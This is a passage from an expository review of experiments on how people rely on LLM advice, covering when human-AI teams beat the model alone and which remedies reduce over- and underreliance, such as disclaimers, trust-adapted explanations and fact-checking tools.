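In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026) asked 85 people to work out, with GPT-4o's help, the five best ways for a household to save energy. They divided participants into four groups by how they rated their own knowledge of building energy use and their own AI literacy, then compared the groups on 20 measures. The groups differed significantly on only one, the rate at which people identified the relevant appliances, and AI literacy drove that difference.

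Jung and colleagues suggest that LLMs have an equalising effect across levels of expertise, but the evidence for this is thin. If the groups didn't differ and the 20 measures were independent, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one significant result. But with about 21 people in each of the four groups, the study was too small to rule out differences that would matter in practice. Participants may also have rated their own knowledge inaccurately, which would obscure any real difference between the groups. The study doesn't show whether knowledge or literacy matters.

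Evidence from education is more favourable. Jung and colleagues cite a study in which students with high AI literacy gave a model more context, worked with it over several turns, and wrote better texts than students who sent generic requests. But Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Those who saw advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who saw unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the training reduced the harm from these errors.

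A performance test would be more convincing than a questionnaire, but it would have to be long. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, the typical uncertainty about one person's individual ability was about as large as the differences between people, so they make no claims about particular users. A short quiz, or a good week with a chatbot, is weak evidence of skill. If one person gets 80% of questions right with a model and another gets 70%, the better user has only a 63% chance of being ahead after 12 questions each. After 100 questions, the chance is about 94%.

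### Combining knowledge and skill

In the ibuprofen example from the first section, the nurse caught 80% of the 10 wrong answers she received, and the other person caught 10% of 30. Suppose skill with the model determines how many answers are right, and knowledge of the subject determines how many errors the person catches. The last column shows how many wrong answers each kind of user would then act on.

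| Subject knowledge | Skill with models | Typical error | Evidence for the error | Wrong answers acted on, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Approves long work without reading it | Weak: a few experts in Ma and colleagues' study | 2 |
| High | Low | Gets a poorer answer than the model could give, or rejects a good one | Moderate for rejecting good answers: Chanda and colleagues' physicians rejected over a third of the right advice that contradicted them | 6 |
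| Low | High | Asks well but accepts a convincing error | Moderate: inexperienced readers in the radiology studies, though nobody measured their skill with AI | 9 |
| Low | Low | Leaves out important facts and can't tell which suggestion is right | Strongest: Bean and colleagues' randomised trial of the public, though with models from 2024 | 27 |

None of these studies tested both knowledge and skill in the same people. Jung and colleagues came closest, but they relied on self-ratings. Knowledge and skill also overlap more than the table shows. The nurse mentioned her diuretic and her kidney test because she knew they mattered, so her knowledge improved the model's answers and also helped her check them.

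Whether prompting skill or subject knowledge helps more depends on how often the model is wrong when it has all the facts. If a newer model were right 98 times out of 100 for someone who asks well, a skilled prompter who knew little about the subject would act on about two wrong answers per 100 instead of nine. A user who knew the subject well but still left out important facts might gain much less.

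## When does a person with a model do better than either alone?

People usually do better with a model than without one, but doing better than the model alone is much harder. In experiments, the pair does worse on average than the better of the two working alone. To improve on a stronger model, a person has to correct more errors than they introduce by rejecting its right answers. This is easiest when the person and the model are about equally accurate and make mistakes on different questions.

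### The condition for beating the model

Suppose a person answers first, sees the model's answer, makes the final decision, and keeps any answer the two share. Let *b* be the share of questions on which only the model is right, and *c* the share on which only the person is right. Then:

model's accuracy = both right + b

team's accuracy = both right + b × RAIR + c × RSR

Subtracting one from the other shows that the team beats the model when:

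c × RSR > b × (1 − RAIR)

The left side is the share of questions on which the person overrules a wrong answer from the model. The right side is the share on which they reject a right answer from the model and keep their own wrong one. In the table of 100 decisions in the first section, *b* was 30, *c* was 15 and both rates were 60%. The person corrected nine of the model's errors but rejected 12 of its right answers, so the team got 72 answers right, compared with 75 for the model alone.

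The team beats the person alone when b × RAIR > c × (1 − RSR). If the model alone does better than the person alone, a team that beats the model also beats the person.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove an equivalent result in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* and call the condition for beating the model "Human Correction". They also prove a more general version for people who sometimes abandon an answer they share with the AI. This version adds the cases where both were wrong at first and the person ended up right, and subtracts those where both were right at first and the person ended up wrong.

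When the person and the model are equally accurate, *b* equals *c*, and the condition becomes RAIR + RSR > 100%. Indiscriminate switching gives exactly 100%, so any ability to tell right advice from wrong is enough. When the model is much more accurate than the person, a slight ability to do so isn't enough.

### Why better models are harder to beat

Suppose a person answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, their errors are unrelated to the model's, and their RSR is 60%. The last column shows the RAIR they would have to exceed to beat the model.

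| Model right | Only the model right | Only the person right | RAIR to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 280 | 180 | 61.4% |
| 800 | 320 | 120 | 77.5% |
| 900 | 360 | 60 | 90.0% |
| 950 | 380 | 30 | 95.3% |
| 990 | 396 | 6 | 99.1% |

With the best model, this person has to accept almost all of its right answers and still reject most of its wrong ones. The possible gain is also smaller, because perfect judgement would add only six right answers to the best model's own total, compared with 180 for the weakest model.

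An expert who is right on 900 of the questions would need a RAIR of only about 72% to beat the model that is right on 950. The gap between the model and the person therefore matters more than the model's accuracy.

### Physicians who fell short of the model

The paper by Chanda and colleagues gives enough detail to apply the condition to their experiment, in which 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease and then saw CORA's answers. The table's two middle rows and the physicians' totals come from the paper, and the other numbers are calculated from those.

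| First answers | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

The physicians improved from 70.8% to 82.6%, but CORA alone would have scored about 87.5% (644 of 736). They overruled CORA correctly 31 times and incorrectly 61 times. They also changed six answers that both they and CORA had right, so they finished 36 correct answers behind CORA.

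The physicians lost more accuracy through underreliance than through false reliance, the problem Chanda and colleagues emphasise. They gave up 17 of their own right answers when CORA was wrong, and rejected 61 of CORA's right answers when their own were wrong. If they had kept all 48 answers that only they had right, they would still have finished 19 right answers behind CORA, whereas accepting all 171 that only CORA had right would have put them 25 ahead.

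Even the physicians' caution about unsupported answers lowered their accuracy. CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements where the physicians saw no supporting citation and either they or CORA had the correct answer. The physicians couldn't have known this, because they got no feedback on whether CORA's answers were correct.

### Other trials with clinicians

Chanda and colleagues write that earlier trials of LLMs without citations also found that physicians with a model did no better than the model alone. The introduction to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement in how physicians managed patients'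 care.

In a trial by Cusacovich and colleagues, 13 family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an assistant running on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6).

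The study mainly compared physicians with and without the assistant, so it is evidence of augmentation. It probably overstates the benefit in practice, because the physicians without the assistant couldn't look anything up. The authors' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

Some clinicians working with an AI have done better than either the clinicians or the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven sets of decisions in which clinicians read a scan, a video or a heart trace, then saw an AI's advice before deciding. The AI systems were not LLMs, and five of the seven were simulated. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts.

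| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding risk in endoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
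| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

In the first four rows, the AI was the stronger partner, and the team did worse than the AI alone. In the last three, the clinicians were slightly stronger, and the team beat both. The X-ray result is the most impressive, but it comes from only 288 decisions.

Campagner and colleagues' own counts suggest that, in the four failures, the teams lost to the AI because clinicians ignored too much of its good advice. In those four tasks, clinicians kept at least 85% of the answers that only they had right, but adopted at most 41% of the answers that only the AI had right. On the knee scans, they overruled the AI correctly 202 times and incorrectly 238 times. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people rely on it too much and stop correcting it.

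### The average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary. A positive number means the team did better.

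| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – when making decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – when creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – when the AI was stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – when people were stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

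On average, then, the experiments found augmentation without complementarity. The loss against the better partner was small. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a *g* of −0.23 means that a randomly chosen team score would beat a randomly chosen score from the better partner about 44% of the time. Results also differed greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

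Teams were more promising at creating content, such as a text or an image, than at choosing among fixed options. Only 34 of the results came from creative tasks, too few to be sure that teams gained at all, but the difference from decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines insight, which people can supply, with routine filling-in, which AI can do as well or better. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions.

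Whether the team did better than either partner alone depended most on which partner was stronger. In one earlier study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, people were right 55% of the time and the team 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the team 90%, which was better than either alone.

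Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. But part of the pattern would appear even if people's judgement were the same on every task. Suppose someone adopts the model's answer in 50% of the cases where only the model is right (RAIR) and keeps their own in 80% of the cases where only they are right (RSR). If only the model is right on 40 of 100 questions and only the person on 20, they correct 16 of the model's errors but reject 20 of its right answers, so they get four fewer right than the model alone. If the numbers are reversed, they gain ten right answers from the model and lose eight of their own, so they get two more right than they would have alone. The person had the final say in more than 95% of the systems, and sticking with a first answer does little harm when that person is more accurate than the model but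 a lot when they are less accurate.

The bird pictures suggest that better judgement matters as well. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's and they kept the answers they shared with it, then when the two disagreed and one was right, people chose the right answer about 86% of the time on the birds but only 60% on the hotel reviews. Always trusting the stronger partner in these disagreements would have been right 61% of the time on the birds and 69% on the hotel reviews.

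These experiments are too old to show much about conversations with current LLMs. The most durable result is probably that a team's performance relative to the model alone depends on whether the person or the model is stronger, because this follows partly from arithmetic. It implies that more teams will do worse than the model alone as models overtake people on more tasks.

### Rare errors that cost a lot

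In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer of an early draft by Vaccaro and colleagues expected AI to have the best average performance more and more often, but argued that people supervise it mainly to prevent rare, serious errors. Even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system. The editors told the researchers that this concern was particularly important, but the published analysis still compares average performance.

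Some errors do more harm than others, so the condition for beating the model can weight each error by its harm. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment prevented 31 of CORA's errors and added 67 of their own. Their involvement would have reduced total harm if the errors they prevented were, on average, more than about 2.2 times as harmful as the ones they added. That could easily be true of some medical decisions, but the experiment used multiple-choice questions and didn't measure harm.

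The objection also assumes that people notice the serious errors. Some are obvious, such as a dose a thousand times too high, but even very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the wrong suggestions in the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. A person who approves nearly every answer without checking it is unlikely to catch an error that occurs once in a thousand answers.

Vaccaro and colleagues also acknowledge that they included only tasks that a person and an AI could each attempt alone, so their average leaves out work that neither could do without the other.

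### Different information and different strengths

A team has more to gain when each partner can solve problems that the other can't. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) identifies two reasons why partners differ in this way, different information and different abilities, and tests each in an experiment.

In the first, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses and then adjusted an AI's estimates. The AI had each house's location, size and number of rooms. One group had the same facts, and the other also saw a photograph.

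| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Team | $160,095 | $148,009 |

People with the photographs were still much less accurate than the AI, but they reduced its average error by about 9%. Without the photographs, the team's advantage over the AI could easily have been due to chance.

The user of an LLM often has similar private knowledge, such as how a patient looks or what a client really wants. Unlike the pricing program, an LLM can use these facts if the user supplies them. Its answer is then more accurate, and the user has less to add when judging it. Private knowledge still helps the user check the answer when they can't put that knowledge into words or don't think to mention it.

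The second experiment kept the AI's accuracy fixed and changed which questions it got wrong. In it, 144 people identified objects in 15 blurred pictures with help from one of two image classifiers, each of which got four pictures wrong. Hemmer and colleagues had trained one classifier to do well on pictures that people find hard, so its errors tended to fall on pictures that people find easy.

| | Ordinary classifier | Complementary classifier |
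|---|---|---|
| Error rate, people alone | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| Error rate, AI alone | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Error rate, team | 24.7% | 14.6% |
| Pictures only the person got right (*c*) | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Share of those the team got right (RSR) | 58% | 89% |

Changing which errors the classifier made, but not how many, reduced the team's error rate by about 10 percentage points. The complementary classifier made more errors that people could correct, and people also corrected a larger share of those errors, presumably because they were sure of their own answers on easy pictures.

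The researchers chose the 15 pictures so that the two classifiers would be equally accurate and make different errors. On the full set of test pictures, the complementary classifier had an error rate of 33.75%, compared with 26.66% for the ordinary one. Training an AI to complement people can therefore make it less accurate by itself, which would be a disadvantage for users who seldom check its answers.

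### One-way advice and conversation

Most of these experiments used one-way advice, in which the AI gives an answer and the person accepts or rejects it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of advice with more than 1,500 people in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They chose AI systems that were about as accurate as people, to give the teams a good chance of doing better than either the person or the AI alone. The tasks were to judge whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative, and to solve problems from the American law school admission test.

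The teams did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. Adding explanations to the AI's answers was no better than showing its confidence. Riedl and Weidmann later reanalysed the data, separating the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The last two columns compare the team with people alone, in percentage points.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
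|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | +6.3 | −10.9 |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | +11.3 | −13.2 |
| Law school problems | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | +24.7 | −14.2 |

People with the AI did worse than people alone on all 23 questions the AI got wrong. This is to be expected when people sometimes follow advice, since wrong advice can lead them to abandon a right answer and seldom helps them find one. The teams did better overall because the AI was right on most questions, but they achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement that would have come from always choosing the better of the person's and the AI's answers.

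Riedl and Weidmann also tested whether the teams' advantage over the better partner would hold for other questions of the same kind. It did for both kinds of review. For the law school problems, the estimated advantage was 4.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 9.9, so it may have depended on the 20 problems used.

By contrast, people in Riedl and Weidmann's main dataset, who could talk to the model, gained even on questions that it got right no more than half the time by itself. Someone with a 50% chance of solving such a question alone would have an estimated chance of about 69% with the model. On questions the model usually got right, the same person's estimated chance would be about 80%.

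These gains could come from people choosing well between two finished answers, rather than working with the model to reach an answer that neither had. Riedl and Weidmann therefore looked at questions that both partners would probably get wrong alone, and estimated how well a perfect judge of their separate answers would do. People whose collaborative ability was well above what their solo ability would predict beat that estimate by 7 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 13.5.

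This is the best evidence that some people build new answers with a model, but it is weak. The estimate comes from a fitted statistical model, and its interval nearly reaches zero. The ceiling is also based on a single answer from the model, but someone in a conversation can ask again and may get a right answer the second time.

Conversation can also lose information, as it did when participants in Bean and colleagues' medical trial left out symptoms. The simple condition for beating the model doesn't cover either effect, because it assumes the model's answer doesn't depend on what the person tells it.

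### Merging two answers

The person doesn't have to decide last. Another method is to collect both answers separately, along with how confident each partner is, and let a formula combine them. For a yes-or-no question, if "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the outset and the partners' errors are independent, the formula multiplies their odds:

odds of "yes" = person's odds of "yes" × model's odds of "yes"

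Suppose a person is 70% sure the answer is "yes" (odds of 7 to 3) and a model gives "no" a 90% probability (odds of 1 to 9 for "yes"). The combined odds for "yes" are 7 to 27, or a 21% chance, so the formula gives "no". If the person were 95% sure, the chance of "yes" would be 68% and the formula would give "yes".

With merging, a persuasive wrong answer from the model can't change the person's mind, because the person answers without seeing it. But the method requires stated confidence to match actual accuracy. If the model's "90%" answers are right only 70% of the time, the first example should have been a tie.

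To do better together than either does alone, a person and a model also need to make errors that are at least partly independent. If each is 80% sure of the same answer, their combined confidence is 94% when their errors are independent, but it should be lower if they share a source of error.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies rules of this kind. It builds on a 2022 statistical model by Steyvers and colleagues that merged people's answers with AI systems' answers. Guo and colleagues summarize that work as showing that the combination can outperform both sides only if their errors have a low correlation. A rule for choosing between two answers can be right only when at least one of them is right. In the earlier example of two models that are each right on 80 of 100 questions, that limits the rule to 96 right answers if the models' errors are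 independent, but to 85 if they tend to fail together.

Guo, Wu and Yiu also propose a threshold for how much correlation a team can tolerate, but it is hard to use. Their formula implies that more accurate partners can tolerate more shared error, but they describe it as implying the reverse. They also exclude conversations in which the partners come up with new answers, so their limits don't apply to the gains that Riedl and Weidmann report.

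### Dividing the work

A third method is to decide in advance who handles which case. For example, the model might answer when it is confident and pass the rest to a person. In this invented set of 100 cases, the model is right on 80 overall and the person on 70:

| | Model confident | Model unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 70 | 30 |
| Model right | 66 | 14 |
| Person right | 49 | 21 |

If the person answers only the 30 cases the model is unsure about, the team gets 87 right, more than either would alone. The person only needs to be right more often than the model on those cases, and doesn't have to recognise any of its errors. Suppose that, over the whole set, the model is right and the person wrong on 23 cases, and the reverse is true on 13. If the person instead reviewed every case, with a RAIR and an RSR of 60%, the team would get about 79 right, slightly fewer than the model alone.

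Dividing the work fails when the cases that are hard for the model are just as hard for the person. If the person got only 12 of the 30 right, the team would score 78. Dividing the work also depends on the model's confidence, which was a useful guide to accuracy for some models in tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues and useless for others. Nobody checks the four cases in which the model is confident but wrong.

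Researchers have seldom tested assigning separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Only three of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed did this. On average, those teams outperformed the better partner alone (*g* = 0.22), but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a sizeable gain or a loss.

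## What helps people rely on the right answers?

Few remedies help people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. Warnings and obstacles often make people follow less of an AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Explanations adapted to how much a person trusts the AI have had the best results so far, but mostly in small experiments with simulated AI.

A remedy should be judged by its effect on both overreliance and underreliance. Suppose a person and a model disagree on 100 questions, and the model is right on 70 of them and the person on the other 30. The person follows 80% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, and so gets 68 answers right. If a warning lowers both rates by 20 percentage points, overreliance falls from 60% to 40%, but the person now gets only 60 answers right. If the person had been right on 70 of the questions and the model on 30, the same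 warning would have raised their total from 52 to 60.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and implicit answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three remedies in a randomised experiment with 400 people. Each participant solved two logic problems from the American law school admission test (LSAT) and estimated the number of chickpeas or jelly beans in two photographed jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers chose the advice at random, so on the logic problems it was right about half the time.

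One group saw plain advice, a recommended answer with a short explanation. A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer that they should verify it. For a third, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability, in red below about 37% and in pink below about 61%. The fourth group saw an *implicit answer*, which was an argument without the answer it supported or, for the jars, a calculation without its last step.

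The table shows how people responded when their first answer differed from the advice. Advice counts as helpful if following it would have improved their answer. For the jars, any move towards the advice counts as following it.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Uncertainty highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: followed unhelpful advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Logic: rejected helpful advice | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
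| Jars: followed unhelpful advice | 85% | 78% | 77% | 57% |
| Jars: rejected helpful advice | 9% | 9% | 7% | 33% |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced overreliance on the logic problems. People given these remedies also rejected helpful advice more often, though these increases could be due to chance. On the jar task, the implicit answer reduced overreliance by 28 points and raised underreliance by 24, both significant changes. Many people apparently ignored the advice rather than finish the sum.

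The disclaimer was the only remedy that significantly improved the balance between the two, and it did so only on the logic problems, not on the jars. On the logic problems, people given plain advice followed helpful advice 1.17 times as often as unhelpful advice, and the disclaimer raised this ratio to 1.62. The p-value for this increase was 0.04, but the researchers made 36 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so one or two would probably have looked significant by chance.

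None of the remedies measurably changed how many logic problems people got right. One reason is that Bo and colleagues count a switch from one wrong answer to another as overreliance, and preventing such a switch doesn't add a correct answer.

The value of these remedies also depends on how good the advice is. If half the advice is helpful, the rates in the table imply that highlighting leads to 57 good decisions per 100 disagreements on logic problems, and plain advice leads to 55. If 80% is helpful, highlighting leads to 54 and plain advice to 62. A remedy that looks useful in an experiment with a deliberately bad model may therefore worsen the decisions of people who use a good one.

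Red highlighting also doesn't necessarily mark a doubtful claim, since a word can be improbable just because several others would have worked equally well. People who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful overall.

Disclaimers are easy to add, but Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore one that appears under every answer. Stronger warnings can also backfire. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes a study by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with the help of an AI whose advice gradually got worse. Urging them to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to lower it.

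### Answering first and forced questions

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an answer, using features that researchers call *cognitive forcing functions*. These might impose a delay, require people to give their own answer first, or ask them a question about the advice.

The best-known test of cognitive forcing, by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, predates ChatGPT. In that test, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). The designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating.

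Answering first gives people something to compare with the model's answer, but it doesn't reliably protect them from following bad advice. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, and those with plain advice still followed 56% of the unhelpful advice on the logic problems. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it can't show whether answering first helped. Committing to an answer could also increase underreliance if people become reluctant to change it.

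Ghosh and colleagues tested forced questions on longer work by having 214 people review GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, and another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

The group that examined assumptions had the lowest rates of overreliance and underreliance, but neither rate differed significantly from that of the group that answered no questions. Its overreliance rate differed significantly only from that of the "what if" group, which had the highest. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, however, people who examined assumptions had 0.45 times the odds of judging the work accurately, compared with people who answered no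 questions.

These results are too inconsistent to support Ghosh and colleagues' recommendation to use questions about assumptions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so people's opinions of a remedy are a poor guide to whether it works.

### Explanations that depend on trust

An explanation can persuade a sceptic to accept right advice, but it can also persuade someone to accept wrong advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to get the benefit without the harm by adjusting the explanation to the person's trust in the AI.

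The participants were graduates answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each answered 30 problems, giving their own answer before seeing a simulated AI's advice and its confidence. After every problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted whether they accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

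The researchers then tested two kinds of explanation. When a person's trust was 4 or lower, the AI gave a *supporting explanation*, with reasons for its answer. When trust was 9 or 10, it gave a *counter-explanation*, with one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. Supporting explanations reduced underreliance when trust was low, and counter-explanations reduced overreliance when trust was high. Showing either kind all the time was less effective and sometimes did harm. In the science task, showing supporting explanations on every question increased underreliance among people with low trust, perhaps because they had already seen the AI give reasons for wrong answers.

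A final experiment on the science questions replaced the simulated AI with Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now old language model. It had 30 people in each group.

| | Ordinary advice | Explanation matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Followed wrong advice, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answer right, when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

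These are among the few results in which both kinds of error fell, but they probably overstate the benefit. The figures cover only disagreements when trust was low or high. The explanations may have changed who reached those levels, so the low-trust moments in the two columns could come from different kinds of people. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which rarely happens outside an experiment.

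Making people with high trust pause for ten seconds before deciding reduced their overreliance, but a pause with a message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce underreliance among people with low trust.

A product would need an estimate of how much each user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate this from the AI's recent accuracy and similar clues, but even their best estimate correlated only moderately (0.51) with people's own ratings. Users already know how they feel about an answer. Someone about to accept it without a second thought can ask the model for the best reasons the answer might be wrong, and someone inclined to dismiss it can ask for the reasons behind it. These experiments didn't test whether people remember to do this without a reminder.

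High trust in a model is sometimes justified. If the model is right far more often than the user, a convincing explanation of why its answer is wrong will mostly cast doubt on right answers.

### Teaching people where a model fails

If a model's errors follow a pattern, people could learn it and avoid relying on the model where it is weak. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people descriptions of the questions that GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong. The lessons didn't improve people's accuracy when they answered questions with the model's help.

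Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason. They first checked whether there was anything to teach, using two measures for each group of similar questions:

coverage = the model's errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 mathematics problems wrong, including 20 of the 60 that involve dividing fractions. The coverage of the fractions group is 20%, because it contains 20 of the 100 errors, and its error ratio is 0.5 (20 wrong to 40 right). The researchers treated a ratio of at least 0.5, or one error in three attempts, as high enough to be worth teaching.

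On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill they required, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%. This suggests that as models improve, there are fewer simple rules to teach, and users may have to relearn the rules with every new model.

The researchers next tested whether the software that finds the patterns was at fault. They had another model rate how closely each method's descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The method from 2023 never averaged above 3.25. A simple method, giving GPT-4o the wrongly answered questions and asking what they had in common, scored as high as 4.47 but did much worse in some tests.

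Finally, Stringham and colleagues questioned how the earlier study had measured success. A person may learn from a lesson that a model is bad at statistics but still be unable to solve the problem alone, so their answer won't improve. The researchers instead asked 20 people to judge whether they should use the model for each of 20 questions, before and after a lesson. Eighteen became better at anticipating when it would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

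This is encouraging but weak evidence. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, they saw the same questions twice, and there was no control group that went without a lesson. Some of the lessons also made people worse at predicting the model's failures. Their accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit, although it rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts.

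The study also used the same descriptions as the 2023 experiment. If people could learn from those descriptions, the descriptions' poor quality can't fully explain why the earlier lessons failed. A more likely obstacle is that, even after correctly deciding not to use the model, people still need another way to get the answer.

### Fact-checking tools

A fact-checking tool can give people another way to check an answer. Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, the Penn State experiment on conversational chatbots, also tested whether such a tool could reduce misplaced trust. Each of 477 people put one question to what they thought was a new AI health assistant and got a reply containing false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

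The researchers randomly varied the assistant's tone and what appeared with its reply. One group saw nothing extra, and a second saw a small icon warning of possible errors. Before going on, a third group had to click a button that checked the reply against evidence, while a fourth could choose whether to click it.

McVerry reports that nearly half of the people given the optional button clicked it. Trust fell only among people who clicked, so the icon alone didn't reduce it. The group that had to click provides better evidence, since people who chose to click may already have been suspicious.

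The experiment measured how credible people found information that was all false, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have done just as well. The result shows that a check can reduce belief in false claims, but the experiment did not test whether a check makes people underrely on true ones.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 gave them three right and three wrong answers. They could click a button to search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

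Checking depended much more on the person than on the answer. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened none. People with more trust in chatbots were less likely to check, and people checked wrong answers no more often than right ones.

People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions with conflicting sources and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search could easily confirm the error. The result therefore doesn't mean that searching is useless.

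People who consulted a second AI source did better overall. But the benefit was measurable only on questions where the chatbot was right, so a second opinion seems to have reduced underreliance more than overreliance. People chose their own sources, so those who consulted a second one may have done better because they differed from the others in other ways.

To test the effect of a warm tone, Yazan and colleagues gave all participants the same chatbot answers, but added emojis and enthusiastic phrases for half of the participants. The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong. It made no measurable difference to their accuracy, so the effect on agreement may be small in practice.

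### Training in AI literacy and prompting

Reading about a model's limits doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from relying on its wrong answers. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly gave some high school seniors a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then solved mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Students adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time. The text didn't significantly reduce this, but Puppart and Aru found that it made students reject more of the correct suggestions.

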